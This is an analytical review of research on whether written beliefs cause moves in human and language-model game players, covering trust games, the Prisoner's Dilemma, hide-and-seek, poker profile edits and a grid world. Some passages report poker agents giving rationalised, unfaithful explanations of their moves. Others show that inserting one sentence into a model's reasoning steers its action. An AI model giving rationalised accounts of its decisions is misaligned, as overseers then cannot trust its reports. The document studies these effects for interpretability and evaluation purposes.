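A worst response means picking the box that the player said the other player was most likely to pick. Asking players about their partner instead of the whole group raised the best-response rate by 21 percentage points, even though they were asked after they had chosen.

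Bauer and Wolff attribute the difference to two biases. One is a consensus bias, the tendency to expect others to choose as you do. In a game that rewards picking different boxes, this bias lowers agreement because it raises the probability a player gives to the other person picking the same box. The other is rationalisation after the fact. When the question is about the person whose choice decides the prize, the player is uncomfortable saying that this person probably picked the same box, and so states a lower probability. Both biases adjust the stated belief to the player's own choice, but in opposite directions.

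The wording may also have affected the choices themselves, since after the first round the players knew which question would follow. In another of Bauer and Wolff's experiments, players chose among €27, €30 and €33 and earned more if fewer others chose the same amount. When the instructions presented this as a series of two-player games, 57% chose €33, compared with 38% when they presented it as one game against the whole group, even though the rules and payoffs were equivalent.

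Another possibility is wishful thinking, in which people expect whatever would make them win. To separate this from rationalisation, Bauer and Wolff used a game in which a player wins by picking the box immediately to the left of the partner's, with the leftmost box counting as next to the rightmost. After each choice, the computer had a 50% chance of replacing it with a random one. A wishful thinker should expect the partner to have picked whatever lets the computer's box win, whereas a rationaliser should state a belief that justifies their own choice. Bauer and Wolff found no evidence of wishful thinking. This game could not fully separate rationalisation from ordinary reasoning, in which the belief comes first, but a further experiment supported rationalisation when the question was about the partner.

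People best responded to their stated beliefs 57% of the time when they were asked about their partner before choosing, compared with 71.5% when they were asked afterwards. That difference would be expected if some of the agreement comes from people fitting their beliefs to their moves. Fitting can't explain all of the agreement, because even 57% is well above the rate from picking boxes at random, which is about 25%, or somewhat more when two boxes tie. Bauer and Wolff consider 57% a plausible estimate of how often people really best respond to their beliefs.

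Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker may have found no substantial order effect because of the payoffs in their games. In the box game, every box is a good choice under some belief, so a player can always find a belief that justifies the choice. In games with unequal payoffs, some moves may be much harder to justify.

Human beliefs also shift when the game and its history stay the same. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked people for their beliefs about the same game five times without giving any feedback. On average, a person's answers spanned 23 percentage points. These shifts strongly predicted the person's moves, even when the beliefs all made the same move best. The history didn't change, so it can't explain the shifts, but a passing thought could have affected both the belief and the move. Some mismatches between beliefs and moves may come from the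 same instability. Wolff and Folli (2024) found that people act against their stated beliefs more often when the experiment makes them less certain.

### Changing the belief by chance

To learn whether beliefs cause choices, an experimenter has to change what people believe without changing anything else that affects their choices. Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsaecker (2014) found a way to do this in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*. In a trust game, expecting a larger return may cause senders to send more. But a sender who believes in a norm of generosity may both send more and expect others to return more, so the two would be correlated even if the expectation had no effect.

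Their solution uses an *instrumental variable*. This is something that changes the suspected cause, is unrelated to any hidden common cause, and can affect the outcome only through the suspected cause. In a 2010 version of the paper, a random process changes the amount that the second player sends back, and only the sender learns of the change. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Chance assigns some senders a favourable change in the repayment and others an unfavourable one. Since chance decides, the two groups should be equally generous on average.
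2. The senders learn about the change and state how much they expect to get back. The receivers don't know about it, so they can't react to it.
3. The senders choose how much to send.
4. The researchers compare the two groups' average beliefs, and then the average amounts they sent.

In this simple version with two groups, the estimate is

effect of the belief = difference in amounts sent / difference in stated beliefs

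Suppose senders who get the favourable change expect €2 more back on average and send €1 more. The estimated effect is then 50 cents more sent for every extra euro expected. If only a norm of generosity linked high expectations to large transfers, the change would raise expectations but not transfers, and the estimate would be zero.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues found a significant effect of beliefs on choices. In the 2012 version of the paper, this effect was only slightly smaller than the estimate from an ordinary regression of choices on beliefs, and the difference was not significant. Norms or other hidden factors therefore seem to have inflated the ordinary estimate only slightly, if at all.

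The method requires that news of the change affect the amount sent only through the expected repayment. If good news also put senders in a more generous mood, the calculation would wrongly attribute the mood's effect to the belief.

With a language model, the design would show that not all of the agreement comes from fitting predictions to moves, because the random change comes before both. But it would not show that the written prediction affects the move. News about the repayment affects a human sender's choice by changing what the sender expects, and the researchers use the stated belief only to measure that expectation. A language model has the news in its prompt and can use it directly to choose an amount, whether or not it also uses its written prediction about the receiver.

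### Belief and action after every sentence

Another approach is to track whether the prediction or the move settles first as a model reasons. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. The model played 250 games of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect in each round. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

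Each game lasted 30 rounds, though the prompt told the model only that there was a 70% chance of another round. The prompt also showed the last ten rounds. The model played 50 games against each of five fixed opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. The other two were tit-for-tat, which began by cooperating and then copied the model's previous move, and Grim, which cooperated until the model defected and then always defected.

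Tirapongprasert and colleagues split each reasoning trace into sentences. After every sentence, they copied the trace up to that point, ended the reasoning there, and added a multiple-choice question. They asked the model either which of the five types the opponent was or whether to cooperate or defect, and read its answers from the probabilities it gave each option.

| Opponent | Point in the trace where the belief settles (median) | Lead of belief over action | Correct type, before → after reasoning | Best move, before → after reasoning |
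|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 29% | 0.126 | 0.91 → 0.96 | 0.34 → 0.94 |
| Always cooperates | 40% | 0.168 | 0.02 → 0.88 | 0.27 → 0.83 |
| Random | 67% | 0.049 | 0.00 → 0.26 | 0.32 → 0.87 |
| Grim | 82% | 0.032 | 0.10 → 0.21 | 0.41 → 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 88% | 0.084 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.71 → 0.35 |

The fourth column gives the accuracy of the model's answers about the opponent, and the fifth gives the probability of the best move. The belief counts as settled once its probabilities stay near their final values. The action settled only at a median of 98% of the way through the trace. Tirapongprasert and colleagues note that earlier work found that reasoning models settle on decisions early, in which case the rest of the text would have little influence on the answer.

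The model can clearly favor one action long before its choice settles. In one round against the opponent that always cooperates, the model became sure of the opponent's type about halfway through the trace. The probability of defecting rose sharply within as few as five sentences and stayed high until the end.

For the third column, Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a cross-lagged model, which tests whether earlier changes in one series help to predict later changes in another. With a lag of one sentence, it has roughly this form:

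change in action = α × previous change in action + β₁ × previous change in belief + error

change in belief = γ × previous change in belief + β₂ × previous change in action + error

The table gives the gap between the standardised coefficients, β₁ − β₂. The gap was positive at every lag and for every opponent, so changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than the reverse. But we can't tell the size of either coefficient from the gap alone. The gap of 0.168 could come from coefficients of about 0.20 and 0.03 or about 0.50 and 0.33, and in the second case changes in action would also predict later changes in belief quite well.

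Even a large gap would show only that the belief changes first. The model usually goes over the history, forms a view of the opponent and works out expected payoffs before it decides. Ten cooperative moves may be enough for it to answer the question about the opponent straight away, but it still has to work out the payoffs before it can answer the one about the move. An agent that reviewed the history, named the opponent, and then copied the opponent's last move would also settle its belief before its action, even though the belief had no effect on the move.

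### What the five opponents reveal

The model identified the random opponent correctly only 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options, yet it gave the best move a probability of 0.87. The best move against a random player is to defect, which earns an average of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 points, while cooperating earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. Defecting is also the best move against an opponent that always cooperates or always defects, so a model that mistakes the random player for either of these will still choose correctly if it acts on its mistaken belief. The result therefore shows that the model can play well here without an accurate belief, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the belief it has.

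The tit-for-tat results are harder to explain if the model simply identifies its opponent and then chooses the best move. Reasoning hardly changed how often the model identified this opponent, but it raised the probability of defecting from 0.29 to 0.65, even though the best move is to cooperate. Against the opponents that always cooperated, always defected or played at random, that probability rose from about 0.3 to between 0.83 and 0.94. Reasoning therefore made the model more likely to defect against all four opponents, whether or not it also made the model better at identifying them.

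The belief may still account for part of that rise. The model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects, against which defecting is the right response. It was more likely to cooperate in the tit-for-tat rounds where it ended with the correct belief. Average accuracy can stay the same while the wrong answers shift towards a type that justifies defection.

Moves can also produce beliefs through the game itself. When the model defects against tit-for-tat, the opponent defects in the next round. After enough mutual defection, the ten rounds in the prompt look the same as ten rounds against an opponent that always defects. The model's own moves have then created the evidence for its mistaken belief, and the same evidence makes another defection look sensible. The belief is a reasonable conclusion from that record rather than a rationalisation of the move.

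Tirapongprasert and colleagues also report that the model had the right answer at some earlier point in 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong one. In one example, it was almost certain of tit-for-tat from about sentence 50 to sentence 67, when it returned to one of its own earlier defections. By sentence 75, the probability of tit-for-tat had fallen to nearly zero and the probability of defecting had begun to rise. The belief changed first, but the reminder of the earlier defection could have affected both probabilities. The 94.6% figure probably overstates how often the model gave up a firm belief, because the probabilities could swing widely within a trace and a brief rise might be enough to count.

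The inserted questions may also change what they measure, although they didn't affect the model's later reasoning because the researchers asked them only on copies. The belief question lists five types of opponent, while the game prompt mentions none, so a model that had only noticed that the other player "usually cooperates" has to turn this into one of the five. The model also has to stop reasoning and answer immediately, so its answer at each sentence may differ from any belief it would have used had it continued.

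### Removing one sentence

Tirapongprasert and colleagues did make one change to the reasoning itself. They removed a single sentence from a trace and ran the model over the shortened text. They then compared its token predictions for each later sentence with its predictions for the complete trace, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Since nearby sentences affect each other more, they divided each result by the average for pairs of sentences the same distance apart in that round. They counted two sentences as dependent if the ratio was at least eight.

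In the round described earlier against the opponent that always cooperates, the model wrote that the opponent had chosen Cooperate in almost all rounds. Removing that sentence changed the model's predictions for the later sentences in which it settled on a belief about the opponent, which shows that the earlier sentence influenced how the model processed the later ones. This is stronger evidence than the order of events, because the researchers changed the text while holding the game and the payoffs fixed.

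But the experiment doesn't measure the effect on the move. A sentence might make certain words more likely later in the trace without making the model more likely to defect. The experiment also leaves the later sentences unchanged, so the model can still read conclusions it drew with the help of the removed sentence. If the model has gone over the history several times, removing one account may have little effect because the others contain the same information. A small effect would therefore not show that the belief is irrelevant.

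A large effect would not isolate the belief's influence either. The sentence about the opponent's cooperation reports what happened in past rounds and also suggests what kind of player the opponent is, so deleting it removes both kinds of information. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the model's internal representations as guiding the decision rather than as its sole cause. Testing the opponent model separately would require editing the belief without changing the account of past rounds.

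## What happens to the move when the written prediction is added, removed or changed?

The simplest intervention is to ask an agent for a prediction as well as a move. If the agent then plays differently, the cause may be the content of the prediction or something else about the longer exchange. Replacing one prediction with another tests the effect of the content more directly, because only the content changes while the amount of text stays about the same.

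### Asking for a prediction first

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a repeated Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players favour different options but would both rather choose the same one. People who play it many times tend to take turns. When GPT-4's partner alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even though it could predict the alternation. The 2025 version in *Nature Human Behaviour* reports better coordination when the prompt asks the model to predict its partner's move before choosing.

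GPT-4 predicted an alternating partner's moves well enough to follow them, but it didn't act on its predictions until the prompt made it write them down before choosing. Suppose a player scores 2 points for matching on its own favourite option, 1 for matching on the other option and 0 for a mismatch. Against an alternating partner, a player who always chooses the favourite scores 2 every other round, an average of 1. A player who follows the partner scores 2 and 1 in turn, an average of 1.5.

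That improvement may not have come from the content of the prediction, since the question also draws the model's attention to the partner and gives it more text to work with before it chooses a move. An experimenter could test this by writing a false prediction into GPT-4's reply, such as that the partner will repeat its last option. If GPT-4 acted on the false prediction and failed to match its partner, the content would matter. If it coordinated just as well, the benefit would come from something else.

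GPT-4 is also an old model, and *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested later ones in a repeated Battle of the Sexes. By the final rounds, Llama 3.1 405B was still largely uncoordinated, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination. GPT-4's failure to adapt in this game therefore can't be assumed to hold for other models. The results don't show that the newer models would follow an alternating partner, though, because players can also coordinate by settling permanently on one option.

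### Adding a whole opponent-modelling module

Some scaffolds add much more than one question. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, extended the Hypothetical Minds design, in which a program scores written hypotheses about the other player. Their agent lets the three highest-scoring hypotheses vote on the opponent's next move. After each round it also calculates its regret, which is the difference between the payoff it received and the payoff it could have had against the opponent's actual move. It then scores each candidate strategy as

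score = (1 − λ) × expected payoff under the hypothesis − λ × regret

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the hypothesis alone decides, and at λ = 1 it has no influence.

In the stag hunt, suppose that λ is 0.5 and the agent bases its regret on the last round, in which the other hunter chose Hare. In that round Stag would have earned 0 and Hare 1, so Stag's regret is 1 and Hare's is 0. Stag now scores 0.5 × 3q − 0.5 and Hare scores 0.5, so the agent hunts stag only if q is above two thirds, instead of the usual one third. An agent that predicts Stag with probability 0.6 would therefore choose Hare, which isn't the best response to its prediction, even though its move depends on that prediction.

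According to Liu and colleagues, language models without any module already do well in simple two-move games. In the Battle of the Sexes, coordination depended on opponent modelling. In rock-paper-scissors and Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, opponent modelling was not enough without the step that adapts the strategy.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the written hypothesis, because removing the module also removes several extra calls to the model and a record of which predictions came true. A cleaner ablation would keep the module running but replace the winning hypothesis with one about a different opponent just before the agent plans its move.

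Payoffs are also an unreliable measure of whether an agent used its prediction. Liu and colleagues describe a Hypothetical Minds agent playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat. Mutual cooperation earns each player 6, mutual defection earns each 2, and a lone defector gets 10. The agent considers only the current round, where defecting earns more whatever the opponent does, so it gets 10 in the first round and 2 in every later round. It could predict every move correctly, play the best response for each round, and still earn far less than a player who cooperated.

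### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

Xie and colleagues used a game in which the right move is easy to work out from a correct prediction. The agent and its opponent each choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker wins a point if both choose the same place and loses one otherwise, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. A match lasts 50 rounds, so scores run from −50 to 50, and winning a round instead of losing it raises the score by two points.

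The opponents are programs. ToM0 learns how often the agent picks each place. ToM1 models the agent as a learner like ToM0 and tries to outguess it. ToM2 considers both kinds of lower-order learner, ToM0 and ToM1. Xie and colleagues can therefore look up what each of these three predicts the agent will do next, and how likely the opponent itself is to choose each place. Of the three simpler opponents, one follows a fixed bias, one learns from rewards, and one uses win-stay/lose-shift, which repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss.

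In the action-only format, the model gives only its move. In the structured format, it first names the opponent's strategy, predicts the next move and states its own best reply. Each condition ran for 20 matches.

| Model and opponent | Role | Change in score with the structured format | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 against ToM2 | Seeker | +1.7 | −1.2 to 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 against ToM2 | Hider | +9.0 | 3.9 to 14.1 |
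| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B against ToM2 | Seeker | +2.1 | −1.0 to 5.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B against ToM2 | Hider | −1.0 | −6.9 to 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B against win-stay/lose-shift | Seeker | −26.8 | −30.4 to −22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B against win-stay/lose-shift | Hider | −31.9 | −34.0 to −29.6 |

As hider, GPT-5.4 won about 4.5 more rounds per match with the structured format. Qwen2.5-32B won 13 to 16 fewer.

The GPT-5.4 comparison is better controlled than the Qwen ones because both formats used the same list of candidate strategies and the same random seeds for the opponent. But Xie and colleagues had turned off the model's usual reasoning, so in the action-only format it could not reason before moving. The 9-point gain may therefore come from writing anything at all before the move. The Qwen comparisons used older runs that also differed in prompts, software and output limits. In one of the prompts, the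 hider had to predict the opponent's next "hiding action", although the opponent was the seeker.

Those flaws may account for some of Qwen2.5-32B's losses. Another possible reason is that, if the model already switched places by habit, asking it to predict and respond may have replaced a winning routine with a poor forecast. Against win-stay/lose-shift, an agent can win every round after the first without predicting anything, just by switching places each time. Suppose the agent is the seeker and searches on the left. If the opponent is there, it has lost and moves right. If the opponent is on the right, it has won and stays there. Either way, the agent should search on the right next. Switching also works for a hider. In one baseline condition against this opponent, Qwen2.5-72B scored exactly 48 in all 20 matches, which is what one loss and 49 wins would give.

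A model may also fail to turn its forecast into the right reply. A seeker should go where it expects the opponent to be, and a hider should go to the other place. In a separate set of runs against ToM2, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B always played the move it had just named as best. As hider, it named the best response to its own predicted move in 959 of 1,000 decisions, but as seeker it did so in only 394, fewer than the 500 expected from guessing. It therefore named the other place about 61% of the time as seeker, which suggests that it often treated both roles like the hider's. GPT-5.4 made no such mistakes in a small test on recorded games, where all 54 of its moves in each of three formats fitted its stated forecast.

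### Training with and without the written steps

A model can also learn to play better without writing a prediction. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on past games labelled with the correct move. When the training examples contained only that move, the model's average result against ToM2 as seeker went from a loss of 13.5 points per match to a gain of 2.3. As hider, its average loss shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. The model improved in both roles too when the examples also included the opponent's strategy and predicted move. The two versions had different amounts of training, so we can't tell which format improves play more.

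Making the written steps agree also doesn't guarantee better play. In another run, Xie and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for accurate probabilities and for consistency between its fields. Each field followed from the one before in at least 99% of decisions, but the probabilities were less accurate than a constant guess of one half, and the model lost 4.4 points per match on average. A different run rewarded correct predictions of the opponent's actual moves and correct replies. The resulting model scored 38.3 as seeker and 33.4 as hider against win-stay/lose-shift, but it only about broke even against ToM2, at 1.0 and 0.5, and lost to GPT-5.4 in both roles. There was no matching test from before this training, so these scores don't measure how much it helped.

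### Giving the agent the right belief

To test the content of the opponent model directly, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a belief about its opponent. They took six recorded ten-round games, one for each combination of role and recursive opponent, and asked the model for a forecast and a move in every round after the first. This gave 54 decisions per condition. Because the games were recordings, the model's answers couldn't affect later rounds.

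The prompt supplied a number for what the opponent believed about the agent's next move. The number was GPT-5.4's own estimate, the true value from the simulator, or a value from a different game. It isn't a prediction of the opponent's move, so the model still has to infer that move from it. If a seeker thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent will go right, it will probably look on the right, so the agent should hide on the left. If a hider thinks the same, it will probably hide on the left, so the agent should again choose the side the opponent doesn't expect and look there.

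GPT-5.4 chose the better move in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%) with its own estimates and in 52 (96.3%) with the true beliefs. Guessing would give about 27. The typical (root-mean-square) error in its forecast probabilities also fell, from about 0.21 to 0.12.

Xie and colleagues also measured how far each move's expected payoff fell short of the better move's. If the opponent goes right with probability 0.7, for example, a seeker expects to gain 0.4 points by going right and lose 0.4 by going left, so going left has a shortfall of 0.8. True beliefs reduced this shortfall by an average of 0.19 points per decision compared with the model's own estimates, and by 0.30 compared with beliefs from other games. The average shortfall was therefore about 0.11 points larger with beliefs from other games than with the model's own estimates.

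GPT-5.4 played better with the right number and worse with the wrong one, in the same rounds with the same history in the prompt. Extra text or attention to the opponent can't explain this, because every condition supplied a number. This is the best evidence here that a written belief can determine a move, although it comes from only one model and six games. It also leaves open whether GPT-5.4 relies on beliefs this way when nobody supplies them. Xie and colleagues note that a simple rule could turn the supplied belief into a move, and "do what the opponent doesn't expect" is such a rule.

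### Using a belief and working one out

GPT-5.4 gained much less when it wrote down the opponent's belief itself. In 24 further recorded games, Xie and colleagues asked it either for a forecast alone or for a forecast and the opponent's belief. Asking for the belief made no clear difference to the accuracy of the forecasts or the quality of the moves. The stated beliefs were further from the truth than a constant answer of one half. Asking what the opponent thinks the agent thinks, or showing the model its earlier answers, gave mixed results in a small pilot.

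When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's exact update rules and had it carry its own calculations from round to round, its probability was within 0.001 of the correct value in 52 of 54 cases, so the difficulty wasn't the arithmetic. The model could follow the rules and use a correct belief, but it had trouble working out that belief from the opponent's moves alone.

Qwen2.5-7B had a similar problem after training to predict the opponent's probabilities. Its typical error was about 0.11 when the prompt included the opponent's type and settings, and 0.23 when it didn't. Further training that left these details out of half the examples reduced the error without them to 0.18, compared with 0.22 for training that always included them. Predictions improved against ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse against ToM0.

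If removing an agent's written opponent model leaves its play unchanged, the agent may be ignoring what it writes, or what it writes may be too inaccurate to help. Replacing the written model with a correct one can distinguish these cases. An agent that ignores the text will play the same way, while an agent held back by bad estimates should improve, as GPT-5.4 did.

### Writing the belief into the agent's own reply

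Xie and colleagues came closer to a real belief edit in an experiment with two trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They inserted the belief at the point in the reply where the model would have written it, rather than in the prompt, and let the model continue. Over 600 decisions, they compared the true belief with one from another game.

Swapping true and false beliefs changed the final move in 62 decisions for one version and 64 for the other, a little over 10%. But the moves were right equally often with true and false beliefs, so about half of the changes improved the move and half made it worse. For the version trained with reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues also report that true beliefs gave no clear advantage in forecasting. The text in the belief field seems to affect the move, but a correct belief doesn't help the model more than a false one.

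Even the 10% is hard to interpret. Many of the false beliefs may have been on the same side of 50% as the true ones, in which case a sensible agent would not have switched because the best move was the same. In 32 of the 600 decisions, the two beliefs were almost identical. The experiment also did not test a field with irrelevant content, which would have shown how often any change to the text alters the move.

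### Changing one number in a poker profile

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest experiment of this kind, and it edits opponent profiles in poker. Six language models played no-limit Texas Hold'em against each other and against five programs with fixed styles, such as one that calls often and rarely raises. The models, all from 2025, were GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 3 Mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Maverick. They played 50 sessions of 30 hands.

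Each agent kept a profile of every opponent, with scores from 0 to 1 for five traits, including aggressiveness, risk tolerance and how often the player bluffs. The model revised the scores after each hand, and the program capped each change at 0.05. The profile also had a sentence describing the opponent's style and another explaining the latest update. The aggressiveness scores were reasonably accurate. After 30 hands, their ranking of the five fixed players correlated with the true ranking at 0.73 to 0.83, depending on the model. For risk tolerance, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.92.

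When it was an agent's turn, the prompt gave it the profiles along with its cards, the pot, the cost of calling and the opponents' recent actions. It told the agent to use the profiles, especially when deciding whether to fold, call or bluff. Wang and colleagues then changed one trait, kept the rest of the prompt the same, and ran the decision again. They did this 50 times for each model and direction. To keep the new score between 0 and 1, they made the change on the scale of log-odds:

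log-odds of the new score = log-odds of the old score ± 2.5

The edit multiplies or divides the score's odds by about 12. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1, so the edit raises it to 0.92 or lowers it to 0.08. In normal play, that rise would take at least nine hands.

The agents made a different move in 26% of cases after edits to aggressiveness and in 27% after edits to risk tolerance. Wang and colleagues report that 89% and 88% of outcomes, respectively, were consistent with the expected direction. They conclude that the profiles causally affect the agents' decisions and that random variation between runs can't explain the effect.

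### When an edit should change nothing

A change rate of 26% is hard to interpret unless we know how many moves should have changed. In the stag hunt, we can work out which moves should change because the threshold is known. The table shows edits of the same size applied to three starting beliefs about the other hunter.

| Stated probability of Stag | After an upward edit | Best response | After a downward edit | Best response |
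|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | Stag | 0.42 | Stag |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | Stag | 0.11 | Hare |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | Stag | 0.02 | Hare |

An agent that always plays the best response would start with Stag, Stag and Hare. It would change its move only when an edit lowers the 0.6 belief or raises the 0.2 belief, because the other four edits don't cross the threshold of one third. Its change rate would therefore be two in six, or 33%. If all of its beliefs had started at 0.9, the rate would have been zero, even though the agent used its beliefs just as well.

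A rate of 26% could therefore come from an agent that uses its profiles perfectly, if about a quarter of the edits cross a threshold, or from one that ignores its profiles and makes a different choice at random a quarter of the time. In poker we can't easily tell which edits should matter, because no formula turns an aggressiveness score into a best move. A player with an unbeatable hand shouldn't fold whatever the opponent's style, while a player with a middling hand might call an aggressive opponent and fold to a cautious one. In hide-and-seek, the simulator gives the right move for every decision, so we can see that GPT-5.4's moves improved.

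### How often the moves change without an edit

The agents ran at a temperature of 0.2, so the same prompt could lead to different moves. Wang and colleagues measured this variation for aggressiveness by repeating the decisions with the original profiles. The table averages their results over the upward and downward edits.

| Model | Original move v. rerun with edited profile | Original move v. rerun with unedited profile | Unedited rerun v. edited rerun |
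|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.2% | 28.1% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 15.3% | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.8% | 22.6% | 17.7% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 26.5% | 25.5% | 24.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.6% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 27.3% | 29.6% |
| Average | 25.3% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

The moves changed almost as often when nobody had edited the profile. For four of the six models, the first two columns differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. The clearest exception is Llama 4 Maverick, whose moves changed 3 percentage points more often with the edited profile. Averages over 50 runs should be accurate to within a few tenths of a point, so this gap is probably real. The ideal baseline would compare two unedited reruns, because the original games may differ from the reruns in other ways.

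Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are similar, but they base their case on the direction of the changes. They argue that random changes should go either way, whereas most changes after an edit went in the direction expected from the edit.

The 89% consistency score seems to cover all decisions and to count an unchanged move as consistent, so it doesn't mean that 89% of the changed moves went the expected way. For risk tolerance, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its move in 72 of 284 decisions after the upward edit (a rate of 0.2535), and its directional consistency was 0.9085. That matches 258 of 284 decisions, but no whole number out of 72 gives 0.9085. The published figures for the other models follow the same pattern.

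A score calculated like this would be high even if the edits had no effect. If 26% of moves changed at random, the 74% that stayed the same would count as consistent. About half of the rest would go in the expected direction by chance, bringing the total to 87%, compared with the 89% that Wang and colleagues found. For risk tolerance, the same calculation gives 86.5%, compared with the reported 88%.

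The shares of folds, calls and raises also suggest that any effect was small. After the edits to aggressiveness, DeepSeek-V3.2 folded about 5 percentage points less often than in the original games, whether the edit made the opponent look more aggressive or less. Because the shift was similar in both cases, it can't be a response to the direction of the edit. Comparing the two edits with each other isolates the effect of direction. In the five models with usable figures, agents raised between 0.03 and 1.8 percentage points more often when the opponent looked aggressive than when it looked passive. GPT-4.1-mini is excluded because one row of its published results contains an apparent error. The consistent sign across the five models hints at a real effect, but for edits to risk tolerance the sign varies between models.

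For most of the models, editing the aggressiveness score changed the move no more often than rerunning the agent without the edit. This is evidence that the small overall shifts in those models don't come from larger shifts cancelling out, as they could if an aggressive opponent made an agent fold some hands and raise others. The evidence supports a weak influence of the score in some models and a clearer one in Llama 4 Maverick, but not the strong causal effect that the headline figures suggest.

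The edit may also have been too narrow to show the influence of the whole profile. Wang and colleagues changed only the number and kept the wording the same, so new phrasing can't explain a result. But a score of 0.92 for aggressiveness could then appear beside a sentence describing the same player as cautious and passive. An agent that reads both may reasonably trust the sentence, or the recent actions listed in the prompt, over the number. Changing the number and the description together would show whether the agent relies on the profile as a whole.

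### Checking the explanations against the cards

The agents in *TriEx* also had to explain every decision before making it. They stated the strength of their hand, their attitude to risk, their goal and at most one opponent profile that had influenced them. Wang and colleagues checked 2,427 of these explanations. A program looked for contradictions with the facts of the game, and a language model read the full record and judged whether each explanation was probably a rationalisation.

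The language model flagged 43% of the explanations and the program flagged 21%. The language model's rate was 31% before any shared cards were on the table and 61% to 65% afterwards. It also varied by player, from 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 55% for GPT-4.1-mini, and was 77% for risky moves and 38% for the rest. The program flagged every one of the 278 risky moves, so it can't separate good explanations from bad ones in those cases.

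Wang and colleagues take the increase after the first betting round as a sign that explanations become less faithful as decisions get harder. However, the judging model's instructions also penalise omissions. An explanation that omits the strength of the hand must receive a low score on that point, even if everything in it is true. Some of the flagged explanations may therefore be incomplete or mistaken about the cards rather than unfaithful.

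The check also doesn't show whether an explanation gives the real cause of a move. An agent might write that it called because its opponent bluffs often. If the opponent does bluff often and the call makes sense with the agent's hand, the explanation will score well, even if the agent would have called with any profile in the prompt. The judging models separately rated how far each agent had used its opponent profiles, and they agreed less on this than on the overall faithfulness of the explanation.

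## Does changing the text test the agent's own reasoning?

GPT-5.4 played hide-and-seek better when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true beliefs, so text about an opponent can change an agent's moves. But developers train language models to use their prompts, so a model that acts on a belief written by an experimenter may still ignore the beliefs it writes itself.

Suppose an agent in a stag hunt writes that its partner will choose Stag with probability 0.6, and it chooses Stag itself. An experimenter then changes the number to 0.2, and the agent switches to Hare. The agent may have worked out the best response to each number. Or it may have chosen Stag by default at first, and switched only because it treated the new number as a hint or a request.

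### One sentence in a grid world

Some of the largest effects of inserted text on an agent's actions come from an experiment without an opponent. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in a nine-by-nine grid. The agent has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid, reasons in writing, and moves left, right, up or down. Its beliefs concern the walls, the key, the door and its own position.

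To find out which move the model favoured partway through its reasoning, the researchers cut the trace and asked for an answer, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma study. They did this at 98,310 points in 1,276 decisions. The model's eventual move had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 in the last quarter. The favoured move changed an average of six times per decision before it settled, and the median settling point was 49% of the way through the trace. In 753 decisions the model clearly stated its choice in the trace, and in all but one of these the favoured move had settled before that statement.

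About half of the reasoning therefore came after the model had a stable favourite, but this figure depends on how "stable" is defined. The probability of the eventual move stayed above 0.8 only from a median of 65% of the way through the reasoning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma study, which required the probabilities to stay near their final values, the action settled 98% of the way through.

Even after the model had settled on a favourite move, its choice was still easy to change. At 240 points, Okcu and colleagues added a sentence in which the model seems to check its work and conclude that its second choice is "the correct move here". The table covers the 201 points where the model wasn't already going to make that move.

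| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Favourite switched to the named move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form, which named no move, changed the favourite at only 9.6% of points. A supportive sentence, which named the current favourite as correct, raised that move's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989. The sentence's content clearly mattered, but that content was a named move, with no fact about the grid that could justify it. The equivalent in a stag hunt would be "the correct move here is Hare", which isn't an opponent model.

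The researchers also asked for the answer immediately after the sentence. In normal play, the model could have rechecked the grid, found a wall and returned to its first choice. The percentages measure which move the model favoured at that moment, which may differ from the move it would eventually have made.

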